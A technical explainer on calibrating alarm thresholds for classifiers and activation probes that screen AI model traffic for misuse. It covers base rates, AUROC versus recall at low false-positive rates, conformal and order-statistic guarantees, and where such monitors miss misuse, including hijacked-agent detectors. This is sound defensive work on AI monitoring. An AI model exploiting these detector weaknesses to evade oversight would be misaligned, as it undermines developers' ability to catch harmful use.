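# Setting alarm thresholds for AI misuse detectors when known cases of misuse are few

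## What a misuse threshold does, and why rare cases make it hard to set

A misuse detector is a program that screens an AI model's traffic for requests that could help someone do serious harm, for instance by writing malware or growing a dangerous pathogen. It scores each item, which may be a single prompt, a conversation or a whole account, and a higher score means the item more closely resembles misuse. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more items from people who are doing nothing wrong.

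Developers of large language models have millions of harmless conversations but few confirmed cases of misuse, and most of the misuse in their logs is unlabeled. Picking the threshold would be routine if they had many confirmed cases to test it on.

### Detectors and what their alarms set off

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the options that Google DeepMind weighed for screening prompts to its Gemini models for cyberattacks. One is a prompted classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a text breaks a policy. Checking every request this way can double the cost of the service if the classifier is as capable as the model it guards. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, which are numbers the model already computes while processing a prompt. The team's best probes were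 nearly as accurate as prompted classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, where the probe screens everything and passes suspicious items to the prompted classifier.

A fine-tuned classifier is a model that developers train for one task on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Technical Report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reasons from a written policy, and reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it. This is a problem for misuse detection, where good labels are scarce.

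Systems respond to alarms in different ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an alarm from a classifier on the model's activations pauses the text streaming to the user while a second check runs. If the check confirms harm, the system blocks the response; otherwise the text resumes. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, Anthropic sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Bans need a lower error rate than pauses because a mistaken ban can lose someone their account, while a mistaken pause only delays them briefly.

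Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, and recall is the share of misuse items that it flags. Together they are the detector's operating point. Unlike these two rates, precision, the share of flagged items that are misuse, depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are misuse. The flag rate is easy to confuse with the FPR, but it is the share of all traffic that the detector flags, so it includes correct alarms as well as false ones. Anthropic reported a flag rate when it said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

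All of these rates also depend on what counts as one item. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how this affects detectors that watch AI agents. If a harmless task gives the detector ten independent chances to raise an alarm, each with an FPR of 5%, then 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. With twenty chances, 64% will. By the same reasoning, an FPR of 0.1% per message becomes nearly 2% per conversation of twenty messages. Messages in one conversation tend to resemble one another, which usually lowers the per-conversation rate, but it can lie anywhere between 0.1% and 2%, and the per-message rate alone is not enough to determine it.

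### The base-rate arithmetic

Take a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them misuse. Its detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It flags 90 of the 100 misuse conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. Of some 10,090 alarms, 90 are real, a precision of about 0.9%. In general:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

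Holding recall at 90% and changing only the FPR gives the following.

| FPR | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 0.011% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 90 | 47% | 0.0019% |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% | 0.0010% |

For half the alarms to be real, the FPR has to fall to roughly the base rate times the recall, which here is 9 in a million. Improving recall instead would not be enough, because at an FPR of 0.1%, even a detector that caught all 100 cases would have a precision of only 1%.

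The recall and FPR in this example are close to what good detectors achieve. Kramár and colleagues found that one of their probes, designed by an automated search, flagged 0.1% of short, ordinary coding prompts and caught about 90% of short attack prompts written or chosen by security experts. Its FPR was 5.4% on harmless cybersecurity questions, and its recall fell to 68% on attacks that unfolded over several turns. The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and a different guess would give a different precision for the same detector.

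Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more believable recall of 70% at the same FPR, the share drops to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such systems, and found that several published detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high.

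He also worried about the person reading the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that most would stop trusting a device entirely by the time half its alarms were false. The 47% row of the table already fails that standard. This concern applies less well to language models, because the first reader of an alarm is now often another model, whose attention does not decline with repeated false alarms. The arithmetic still applies to the alarms that model passes on to people.

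Test sets usually contain far more misuse than real traffic does, which hides the problem. On a set that is half misuse, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and the mixed speech called Surzhyk, warns of this and recalculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Few other studies do this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Where test sets included both normal and abnormal behavior, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

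### The ROC curve at very low false-positive rates

Researchers often summarise a detector with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is popular because it can be calculated without choosing a threshold or knowing the base rate.

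Both conveniences are drawbacks here. The AUROC is the average of recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%. The range below 0.1% is a thousandth of that span, so a detector's recall there can change its AUROC by at most 0.001. A detector that scores one harmless conversation in a thousand above all misuse, and the rest below it, has an AUROC of 0.999, yet it catches no misuse at any threshold that keeps the FPR below 0.1%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) restates an argument from earlier security research by Carlini and colleagues that researchers should instead report recall at a stated low FPR, because the average includes high FPRs at which nobody would run the system.

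Measured gaps between a detector's AUROC and its recall at a fixed false-alarm rate can be large. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in its input. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of 38 positive cases. This was the worst of Gao's results, and the test was small, just under the minimum of 40 cases that Gao had set in advance. Still, a true recall much above 8% would be unlikely to produce 38 misses out of 38. On two other benchmarks, detectors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 had recalls of 64% and 72% respectively at the 5% setting, so the detector with the higher AUROC had the lower recall. A 5% false-alarm rate is also generous, since in the example above it would mean half a million false alarms a day.

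Abbasi and colleagues account for the base rate. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions, by adding or removing ones that look suspicious, moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. Two percent is still a high base rate. If misuse occurred in 1 in 100,000 sessions, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about one alert in 25,000 would be true.

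### Why confirmed cases are missing

The worked example assumed that somebody knew which 100 conversations were misuse. In practice, a conversation is labeled only if someone reviews it, and people mostly review conversations that an earlier detector flagged. Anthropic states in its privacy documentation that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains, and that people review them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. The cases confirmed this way are therefore ones the earlier detector could already catch.

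Testing a new detector on misuse that an old detector found overstates the new one's recall if the two are similar. Suppose the old detector flags 60 of the day's 100 misuse conversations and reviewers confirm all 60. The new detector catches 57 of those 60, an apparent recall of 95%. If it catches only 10 of the 40 that the old detector missed, its true recall is 67%, but the developer can't tell this from its records because nobody has seen those 40.

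Developers try to widen the range of test cases. OpenAI tests its misuse monitors on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not observed in use. This mix covers more kinds of misuse. But OpenAI built it to be challenging, and its proportions don't necessarily match those of real misuse, so recall on the test set may not be close to recall on live traffic.

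Reviewers also cannot always tell from a conversation whether it is misuse. Many requests are dual-use, meaning that the same help can serve legitimate or harmful ends. In describing Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as building ransomware down to benign work such as debugging. Writing an exploit for a software flaw falls in between, under high-risk dual use. Both criminals and contracted penetration testers write exploits, so the right label depends on who is asking and with what authorisation. The transcript may not show either, and two competent reviewers can reasonably label it differently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same problem in biology. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of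 snake venom, and adds that sophisticated attackers exploit the ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked the labels in two well-known public collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and found that the labels did not reliably track actionable harm. They therefore treat their recall figures as the share of attack prompts caught and make no claim about how much harm a detector would prevent.

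Privacy further limits what providers can learn about misuse, because reviewers cannot label a conversation once the provider has deleted it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required that it keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, arguing that some attacks show up only across many requests and that the data would also help it find false positives. The rule lasted less than three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped it because banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under it.

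### What a developer can measure without labels

Measuring the flag rate requires only a count of alarms, without any labels. The flag rate also gives an upper limit on the FPR, because false alarms cannot outnumber alarms. When misuse is very rare, the two rates are nearly equal. In the example, the flag rate is 0.1009% and the FPR is 0.1%.

A developer can learn almost nothing about recall from the flag rate. With the FPR at 0.1%, a detector that missed every case of misuse would flag about 10,000 conversations a day, and one that caught every case would flag about 10,100. The number of false alarms varies by around 100 from day to day by chance alone. Counting over more days would average out this variation, but the developer would also have to know the FPR to within a fraction of a percent of its value, which is difficult because harmless traffic keeps changing.

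Reviewing a sample of the alarms provides somewhat more information. It gives an estimate of precision, to the extent that reviewers can classify the dual-use cases. Multiplying precision by the number of alarms gives the number of true alarms, here 90 a day. That number is the product of two unknowns, the amount of misuse and the recall. Ninety true alarms could mean 100 cases at a recall of 90%, 900 at 10%, or 9,000 at 1%. To distinguish these possibilities, someone has to read conversations that the detector did not flag. If there were 9,000 cases, about one unflagged conversation in 1,100 would be misuse, and a random sample of several thousand would probably include some. If there were 100, the detector would have missed ten, and a reviewer would have to read about a million randomly chosen unflagged conversations to find each one.

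## Theory: what a threshold set on harmless traffic guarantees

A developer with few confirmed cases of misuse can still set a threshold using harmless traffic alone. The simplest method is the quantile rule. The developer scores a calibration set, a sample of n conversations presumed harmless, and sets the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the target false positive rate (FPR). With 10,000 conversations and a target FPR of 0.1%, ten scores may lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score.

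The FPR is now exactly 0.1% on the calibration set. It will be somewhat higher or lower on future traffic, because a different sample of 10,000 would have produced a different threshold. The likely size of this error does not depend on how the detector works, so a developer can calculate it in advance and decide how many harmless conversations to collect. The calculation covers only false alarms, because recall depends on the scores the detector gives to misuse, and the calibration set should contain no misuse. Any misuse that slips in unnoticed tends to raise the threshold, which lowers both the FPR and the recall.

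### How far the actual FPR strays from the target

Assume for now that no two scores are equal and that the calibration conversations are independent draws from the traffic the detector will screen. Replace every score by the share of all harmless traffic that scores below it. For any detector, these shares fall evenly between 0 and 1, so setting a threshold is the same problem as dropping n points at random on a line of length 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, the actual FPR is the length of line beyond the k-th point. That length follows a known distribution:

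FPR ~ Beta(n − k + 1, k)

Let r = n − k + 1 be the threshold's rank counted from the top, so that r is 1 for the highest score and 11 for the eleventh-highest. The FPR averages r ÷ (n + 1), and its standard deviation is about 1/√r times that average. A million calibration items therefore give no more relative precision than a thousand if the threshold is the eleventh-highest score in both cases.

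*FARE* (2026), a paper on catching bait-and-switch image generators, applies this distribution to 10,000 calibration scores. It sets the threshold at the 50th-highest score for a target FPR of 0.5% and at the 10th-highest for 0.1%. In nine calibration sets out of ten, the actual FPR lies between 0.39% and 0.62% for the 0.5% target, and between 0.054% and 0.157% for the 0.1% target. On the service with 10 million conversations a day, the 0.1% target could produce from about 5,400 to 15,700 false alarms a day, depending on which 10,000 conversations the developer sampled.

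The plain quantile rule also exceeds its target FPR about half the time. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each, about half of them harmless, and used each to set a threshold with a target FPR of 5%. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several subsets of the data, did no better.

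### Adding a safety margin

The remedy is to set the threshold a few ranks higher than the quantile rule would. To see how many, let α be the highest acceptable FPR, and let q be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. Nobody knows q. The k-th smallest calibration score is too low a threshold only if it falls below q, and that happens only if at least k of the n calibration scores fall below q. Each one does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of a bad threshold is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

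v(k) = sum over j from k to n of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Tong and colleagues built their "umbrella algorithm" on this formula, so named because it works with any method that produces a score. The developer splits the harmless data in half, trains the detector on one half together with whatever misuse examples exist, and scores the other half. The developer then computes v(k) for every rank and takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the tolerated chance of failure. This setting is called Neyman-Pearson classification, after the statisticians who framed hypothesis testing as minimizing one kind of error while capping the other. More training data can improve recall, but the cap on the FPR holds even for a badly trained detector.

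The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, where k = n and the formula shrinks to (1 − α)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the smallest usable calibration set:

n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 harmless items to guarantee an FPR below 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The number needed is about 3 divided by the FPR limit. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if a threshold at the highest harmless score cannot give the guarantee, no lower threshold can. In the previous section's example, half of the alarms were real only when the FPR fell to about 9 in a million, and guaranteeing that rate takes about 333,000 independent harmless conversations. A large developer has that many, but someone testing a detector on a public benchmark usually does not.

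With a calibration set of the minimum size, though, the threshold is the highest of 2,995 scores, which is usually much stricter than the target requires. The table shows how this gap shrinks as the calibration set grows, for a guaranteed FPR of 0.1% at 95% confidence.

| Calibration items | Threshold | Average actual FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest score | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% |
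| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% |
| 1,000,000 | 948th highest | 0.095% |

With 10,000 items, the developer uses only half of the false alarms it was willing to accept, and it misses any misuse that scores between the 5th-highest and 10th-highest items.

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tried this kind of threshold on detectors of defects in photographs of manufactured parts. With 150 defect-free images for calibration, the lowest FPR limit Deng could guarantee at 95% confidence was 1.98%. Deng chose a limit of 10%, which made the ninth-highest calibration score the threshold and should give an average FPR of 6.0%. Measured averages for nine combinations of detector and camera setup ranged from 4.8% to 6.8%. On a second data set, one of six calibrated thresholds had a measured FPR of 12.3%.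 The guarantee allows for such results, because each threshold has about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit.

Recall varied much more. For one of Deng's detectors, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006 across three random splits of the data, while recall at the calibrated threshold ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. A threshold set among the few highest harmless scores can change a lot from sample to sample, and if many defects score in that range, recall changes with it.

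A calibration procedure should set no threshold when the calibration set is too small to support the guarantee. In one of Gao's tests of detectors for AI agents, only 23 independent harmless cases were available. Even a guarantee that the FPR is at most 10% requires 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. A detector without a threshold raises no alarms, so its measured FPR was zero, and Gao warns against reporting that as a success.

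The same arithmetic can be used to set a threshold on cases of misuse instead of harmless traffic. To guarantee a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a developer would need only 29 confirmed cases and would set the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one. Tong and colleagues did something similar with 6,365 historical observations, of which 60 preceded a state-led mass killing. For their best model, they suggested that a miss rate of at most 20%, at 90% confidence, was reasonable for someone who could accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations. The 29 cases of misuse would have to be independent draws from all misuse on the service, which rules out cases that an earlier detector found and examples that a red team wrote. The FPR could also be very high if even one of the 29 looks like ordinary traffic.

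### Guarantees on average and guarantees with confidence

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any model's scores into decisions with a known error rate by comparing each new item with a calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use it to detect items that do not belong with the rest. For a new conversation with score s, the conformal p-value is

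p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) ÷ (n + 1)

The detector flags the conversation if p is at most α. Suppose the new conversation is harmless and exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. Then its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the detector flags it with probability at most α. This rule differs very little from the quantile rule. With 10,000 calibration items and a target of 0.1%, the threshold moves from the eleventh-highest score to the tenth-highest.

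This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer could have drawn. A developer has only one, and with that set the actual FPR may stay above the target for as long as the threshold is in place. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration items and a target of 1%, an actual FPR above 1.5% is still quite possible; under the Beta distribution, the chance is about 1 in 30. The umbrella algorithm gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets, but only for a target fixed beforehand. A developer who compares several thresholds or detectors and keeps the best no longer has confidence 1 − δ.

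Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that, with probability 1 − δ, are valid at every level at once. The adjustment lowers recall somewhat. With 1,000 calibration items and δ of 10%, a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, an older and simpler bound, also covers every threshold but is far too loose for rare alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes using this inequality to set thresholds on safe data. The inequality adds the same margin, √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), to every FPR, however small. At 95% confidence, the margin falls to 0.1% only with about 1.8 million calibration items, whereas the order-statistic method can guarantee an FPR of 0.1% with 2,995.

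Even the average guarantee can improve on common practice. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared ways of setting thresholds for language models that screen email for phishing. At a target FPR of 1%, the non-conformal methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one threshold, for a Claude model, exceeded it by 3 points. The conformal thresholds stayed within the target on test emails from the same source. The conformal rule differs from the plain quantile by about one rank, so sampling luck probably explains little of this gap. The paper also discusses two standard alternatives, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which are meant to make a model's probabilities accurate on average but do not control the FPR at any one threshold.

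Conformal p-values can also control precision directly. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts a day's m p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most f × j ÷ m, where f is the chosen limit on the share of flagged items that are false alarms, and flags the j conversations with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of false alarms at or below f on average, without requiring the base rate. The procedure still needs a lot of calibration data. If f is 50% and the procedure flags 90 cases of misuse and 90 harmless conversations out of 10 million, the cutoff is 0.5 × 180 ÷ 10,000,000, or 9 in a million. A conformal p-value from n calibration items cannot be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so with fewer than about 111,000 items no conversation could meet that cutoff.

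Pooling p-values is riskier. To test whether a batch of conversations contains any misuse, a developer might use Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values are dependent because they share one calibration set, and an unlucky set makes them all too small. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least about 72%. Bates and colleagues also derive a corrected version of the test.

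### A check against measured false-positive rates

An experiment in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) lets us compare the Beta distribution with a real detector. The detector looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in AI-generated text so that it can be recognized later. Ordinary text without the watermark serves as the harmless traffic. Samaraweera and Shekhar split 1,000 such texts at random, set a threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 of them, and measured the FPR on the other 800. They did this for 20 random splits.

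The measured FPR averaged 4.84%, close to the target, but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. In theory, chance alone would produce nearly the same spread. Setting the threshold at the tenth-highest of 200 scores gives the actual FPR a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Measuring it on only 800 texts adds about 0.8 points of noise, and the two combine to 1.7. A better watermark detector would therefore show the same spread.

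Recall varied too, with a mean of 77.8% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Someone comparing two detectors on one split each could easily mistake a lucky threshold for a better detector. Samaraweera and Shekhar recommend that developers report this variation alongside the threshold. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that the FPR would stay below 5% with the same 200 texts would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, and the average FPR would fall to about 2.5%.

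### Thresholds beyond the highest score

A developer may need an FPR that the calibration set is too small to support. This happens when harmless examples are hard to collect, such as when each one is a full run of an AI agent. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate, because for most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Its scale parameter σ sets how large the excesses typically are, and its shape parameter γ sets how fast the tail thins out. The tail is heavy when γ is positive, is exponential when γ is zero, and ends at some maximum score when γ is negative.

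Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turned this into an algorithm called SPOT. It takes about 1,000 initial values, sets t at their 98% quantile, fits σ and γ to the excesses by maximum likelihood, and solves for the threshold z that a share α of values should exceed:

z ≈ t + (σ ÷ γ) × ((α × n ÷ N)^(−γ) − 1)

N is the number of values above t. SPOT then flags any value above z and keeps refining the fit with new values between t and z. If t is low, the excesses include scores from outside the tail and the Pareto shape fits them poorly, while a high t leaves few excesses and makes the estimates noisy.

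Suppose we have 10,000 harmless scores on an open-ended scale, with 200 of them above t = 4, and a target FPR of 0.001%, or one false alarm in 100,000. We cannot guarantee that rate with only 10,000 scores. Here α × n ÷ N is 0.0005. If the fit gives σ = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 13.1. With the same σ but γ = 0, the formula becomes t + σ × ln(N ÷ (α × n)) and the threshold is 10.1. With γ = −0.1, it is 8.3.

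These differences matter because 200 excesses determine γ only to within about 0.07, even when the Pareto form is exactly right. If the true γ is 0.1 and the developer sets the threshold at 10.1 because it believes γ is 0, the actual FPR is 0.007%, seven times the target. If the true γ is −0.1, the same threshold gives almost no false alarms and misses any misuse that scores between 8.3 and 10.1. The developer can't check which has happened without collecting more harmless traffic, and it extrapolated because it didn't have enough.

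Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on random numbers from a normal distribution, with α at 0.1%, and found that the threshold came close to its true value and got closer as data accumulated. However, a small error in the threshold can cause a proportionally larger error in the FPR. In that test, a threshold 5% too low would raise the FPR from 0.1% to about 0.17%. They also ran SPOT on recorded network traffic to detect a kind of scanning attack in 50-millisecond windows. With α at 0.01%, it caught 86% of the attack traffic with just under 4% false positives. The 4% can't be compared directly with α, because α applies to windows and the 4% applies to individual network flows. When a window set off an alarm, SPOT flagged every flow in it.

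Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, extrapolated more carefully than most studies do. Khosla's detector looks for hardware faults in the large matrix multiplications that AI models rely on, checking each of a multiplication's 4,096 rows. Khosla wanted no more than one false alarm per million multiplications, so the FPR per row had to be about 2.4 in 10 billion, but the calibration data held only about 80 million rows. Khosla wrote down the method before looking at the tail, fitted the Pareto distribution above two different cutoffs, and got thresholds that agreed within 6%. A third fit failed because the stored data left out too many of the smaller excesses.

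Agreement within 6% was well inside the factor of two that Khosla had set as the limit, but this far out in the tail, a small change in the threshold changes the FPR a lot. According to the fit with the higher cutoff, faultless rows would exceed the chosen threshold about 16 times as often as intended. One of Khosla's pilot runs also supports this fit, though a single event is weak evidence. The largest value among the run's 2,000 faultless multiplications was above the chosen threshold, which should happen in only about one such run in 500 if the FPR were as intended.

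Siffer and colleagues assume that values are independent and come from a single-peaked distribution that does not change, but the harmless traffic a misuse detector sees is a mixture. Kramár and colleagues' probe, for example, flagged harmless cybersecurity questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. A small group such as security professionals may produce nearly all the false alarms at very high scores, while most of the excesses used in the fit come from everyone else.

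A different failure can occur when scores have a maximum, as probabilities do, because the estimated threshold can exceed it. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which uses extreme value theory to limit a detector's misses, includes a test in which scores were spread evenly between 0 and 10, and every estimated threshold was above 10. A misuse detector with such a threshold would never raise an alarm. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses the Pareto method to set thresholds for data streams, tests the method at target rates of 1% and 0.1%, but not at rates too low for the calibration set to measure directly, where a developer would need it most.

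*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls an extreme-value threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". That seems right. An extrapolated threshold is a reasonable starting point when there is no better option, but the developer should replace it once there is enough harmless traffic to set one from the order statistics.

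### Tied scores

The calculations so far assumed that no two scores are equal. Prompted classifiers often produce ties, because developers ask them for a whole number, say from 0 to 10. Suppose that out of 10,000 harmless conversations, 60 score 8, 30 score 9, 10 score 10, and the rest score lower. Flagging everything above 8 gives an FPR of 0.4% on this sample, and flagging everything from 8 upward gives 1%. A developer who wants at most 0.5% therefore has to use the threshold that gives 0.4%. One who wants a guarantee of 0.1% at 95% confidence can have at most four calibration scores above the threshold. Because ten conversations share the top score, the threshold has to be 10, and the detector can't flag anything.

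Gao and Deng both show that the guarantee holds despite ties if the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. The FPR may then be much lower than the target, but the chance of exceeding the target does not grow. If the detector also flags scores equal to the threshold, the guarantee fails. In the example, flagging those scores raises the sample FPR from zero to 0.1% when the threshold is 10, and from 0.4% to 1% when it is 8. Gao found that an earlier version of the study's code flagged scores equal to the threshold and corrected it, which changed no test decisions. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break the ties and bring the FPR close to the target, but the detector would then treat identical conversations differently.

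A finer score is a better solution when one is available. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a developer who can read those probabilities can use them instead of the whole-number score.

### Dependence between calibration items

The confidence guarantee also requires independent calibration items, and messages from one user are not independent. A novelist who writes about poisoners may send dozens of high-scoring messages, so a calibration set with two such novelists will produce a different threshold from one with none. For example, a calibration set might contain 10,000 messages, 20 from each of 500 users, with a correlation of 0.3 between whether one message scores above the threshold and whether another from the same user does. The usual correction from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.3, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,500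 independent messages. That is half the number needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

Gao points out that exchangeability, the weaker condition behind conformal p-values, is not enough here. If all the calibration messages came from one randomly chosen user, and the next message came from the same user, the messages would be exchangeable. The guarantee would hold on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, but the threshold from any single repetition would reflect one user's habits.

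The simplest fix is to sample one conversation per user. If that discards too much data, a developer can keep all of it and resample whole users when estimating uncertainty. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) similarly estimates errors by resampling entire runs of a particle physics experiment at CERN, because the blocks of data within a run are correlated. It also treats exchangeability as an assumption to test, since the calibration and test data come from periods weeks apart, and it measures the FPR on fresh clean data.

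Gao's results show what can happen when the assumption fails. On a benchmark of AI agents facing planted instructions, thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Gao had set them with 95% confidence of staying below 10%, so an unlucky calibration set is an unlikely explanation. A difference between the calibration and test cases is more plausible. More calibration data of the same kind would not have helped, because it would only have made the estimate of the wrong distribution more precise.

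### Setting the threshold for the unit that matters

When a provider bans accounts, the FPR that matters is the share of harmless accounts that get flagged. False alarms build up over an account's messages just as they do within a conversation. At an FPR of 0.05% per message, a harmless account with 200 independent messages has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm. To get an FPR of 0.1% for such an account, the provider has to lower the rate per message to 0.0005%.

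The developer could reach that in two ways. One is to calibrate on single messages with a target of 0.0005%, which takes about 599,000 independent messages at 95% confidence. The other is to calibrate on the highest score from each harmless account. A target of 0.1% then takes 2,995 accounts, which is also 599,000 messages at 200 per account. The second method requires the accounts to be independent of one another, but not the messages within an account, because the highest score already reflects any dependence among them.

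Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to whole conversations in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor scores a conversation after every turn and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. They choose the threshold by counting how many complete safe conversations would set off an alarm at any point. One version of their rule requires that (alarms + 1) ÷ (n + 1) stay below the target, which is the conformal rule applied to conversations. Another gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence, but requires a stricter threshold. Both versions kept false alarms within the target on a collection of red-team conversations and a set of harmful single exchanges. Recall depended on the classifier that supplied the scores. It was close to 100% on the single exchanges, which used a specially trained classifier, and below 80% on the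 red-team conversations, which used a general-purpose one.

Even with a guarantee for the average account, a false alarm is more likely for accounts with more messages. If messages are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.0005% per message gives a harmless account with 10 messages a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, and one with 5,000 messages a 2.5% chance. The provider's mistaken bans would fall mostly on its heaviest users. It could set separate thresholds for light and heavy accounts, but each group would then need its own 2,995 accounts for a guarantee of 0.1%.

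Scoring the same account repeatedly has a similar effect. If a provider checks every account daily with an FPR of 0.1% per check, and the checks are independent, about 3% of harmless accounts will trigger an alarm within 30 days. The real figure is likely to be lower because daily checks cover mostly the same messages. It can rise again if the detector is a prompted classifier whose score for the same text varies between runs, because each check gives a borderline account another chance to cross the threshold. Calibration therefore has to replicate the whole procedure on harmless accounts, with the same number of checks over the same period, and record each account's highest score.

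## Theory: learning from logs that contain unlabelled misuse

A calibration set drawn from a service's logs usually contains some misuse that nobody has labeled. The developer sets the threshold so that a share a of the logs scores above it, and takes a to be the FPR, but a is really the flag rate. With base rate p and recall R,

a = p × R + (1 − p) × FPR, so FPR = (a − p × R) ÷ (1 − p)

The FPR cannot be negative, so recall can never exceed a ÷ p, however good the detector is.

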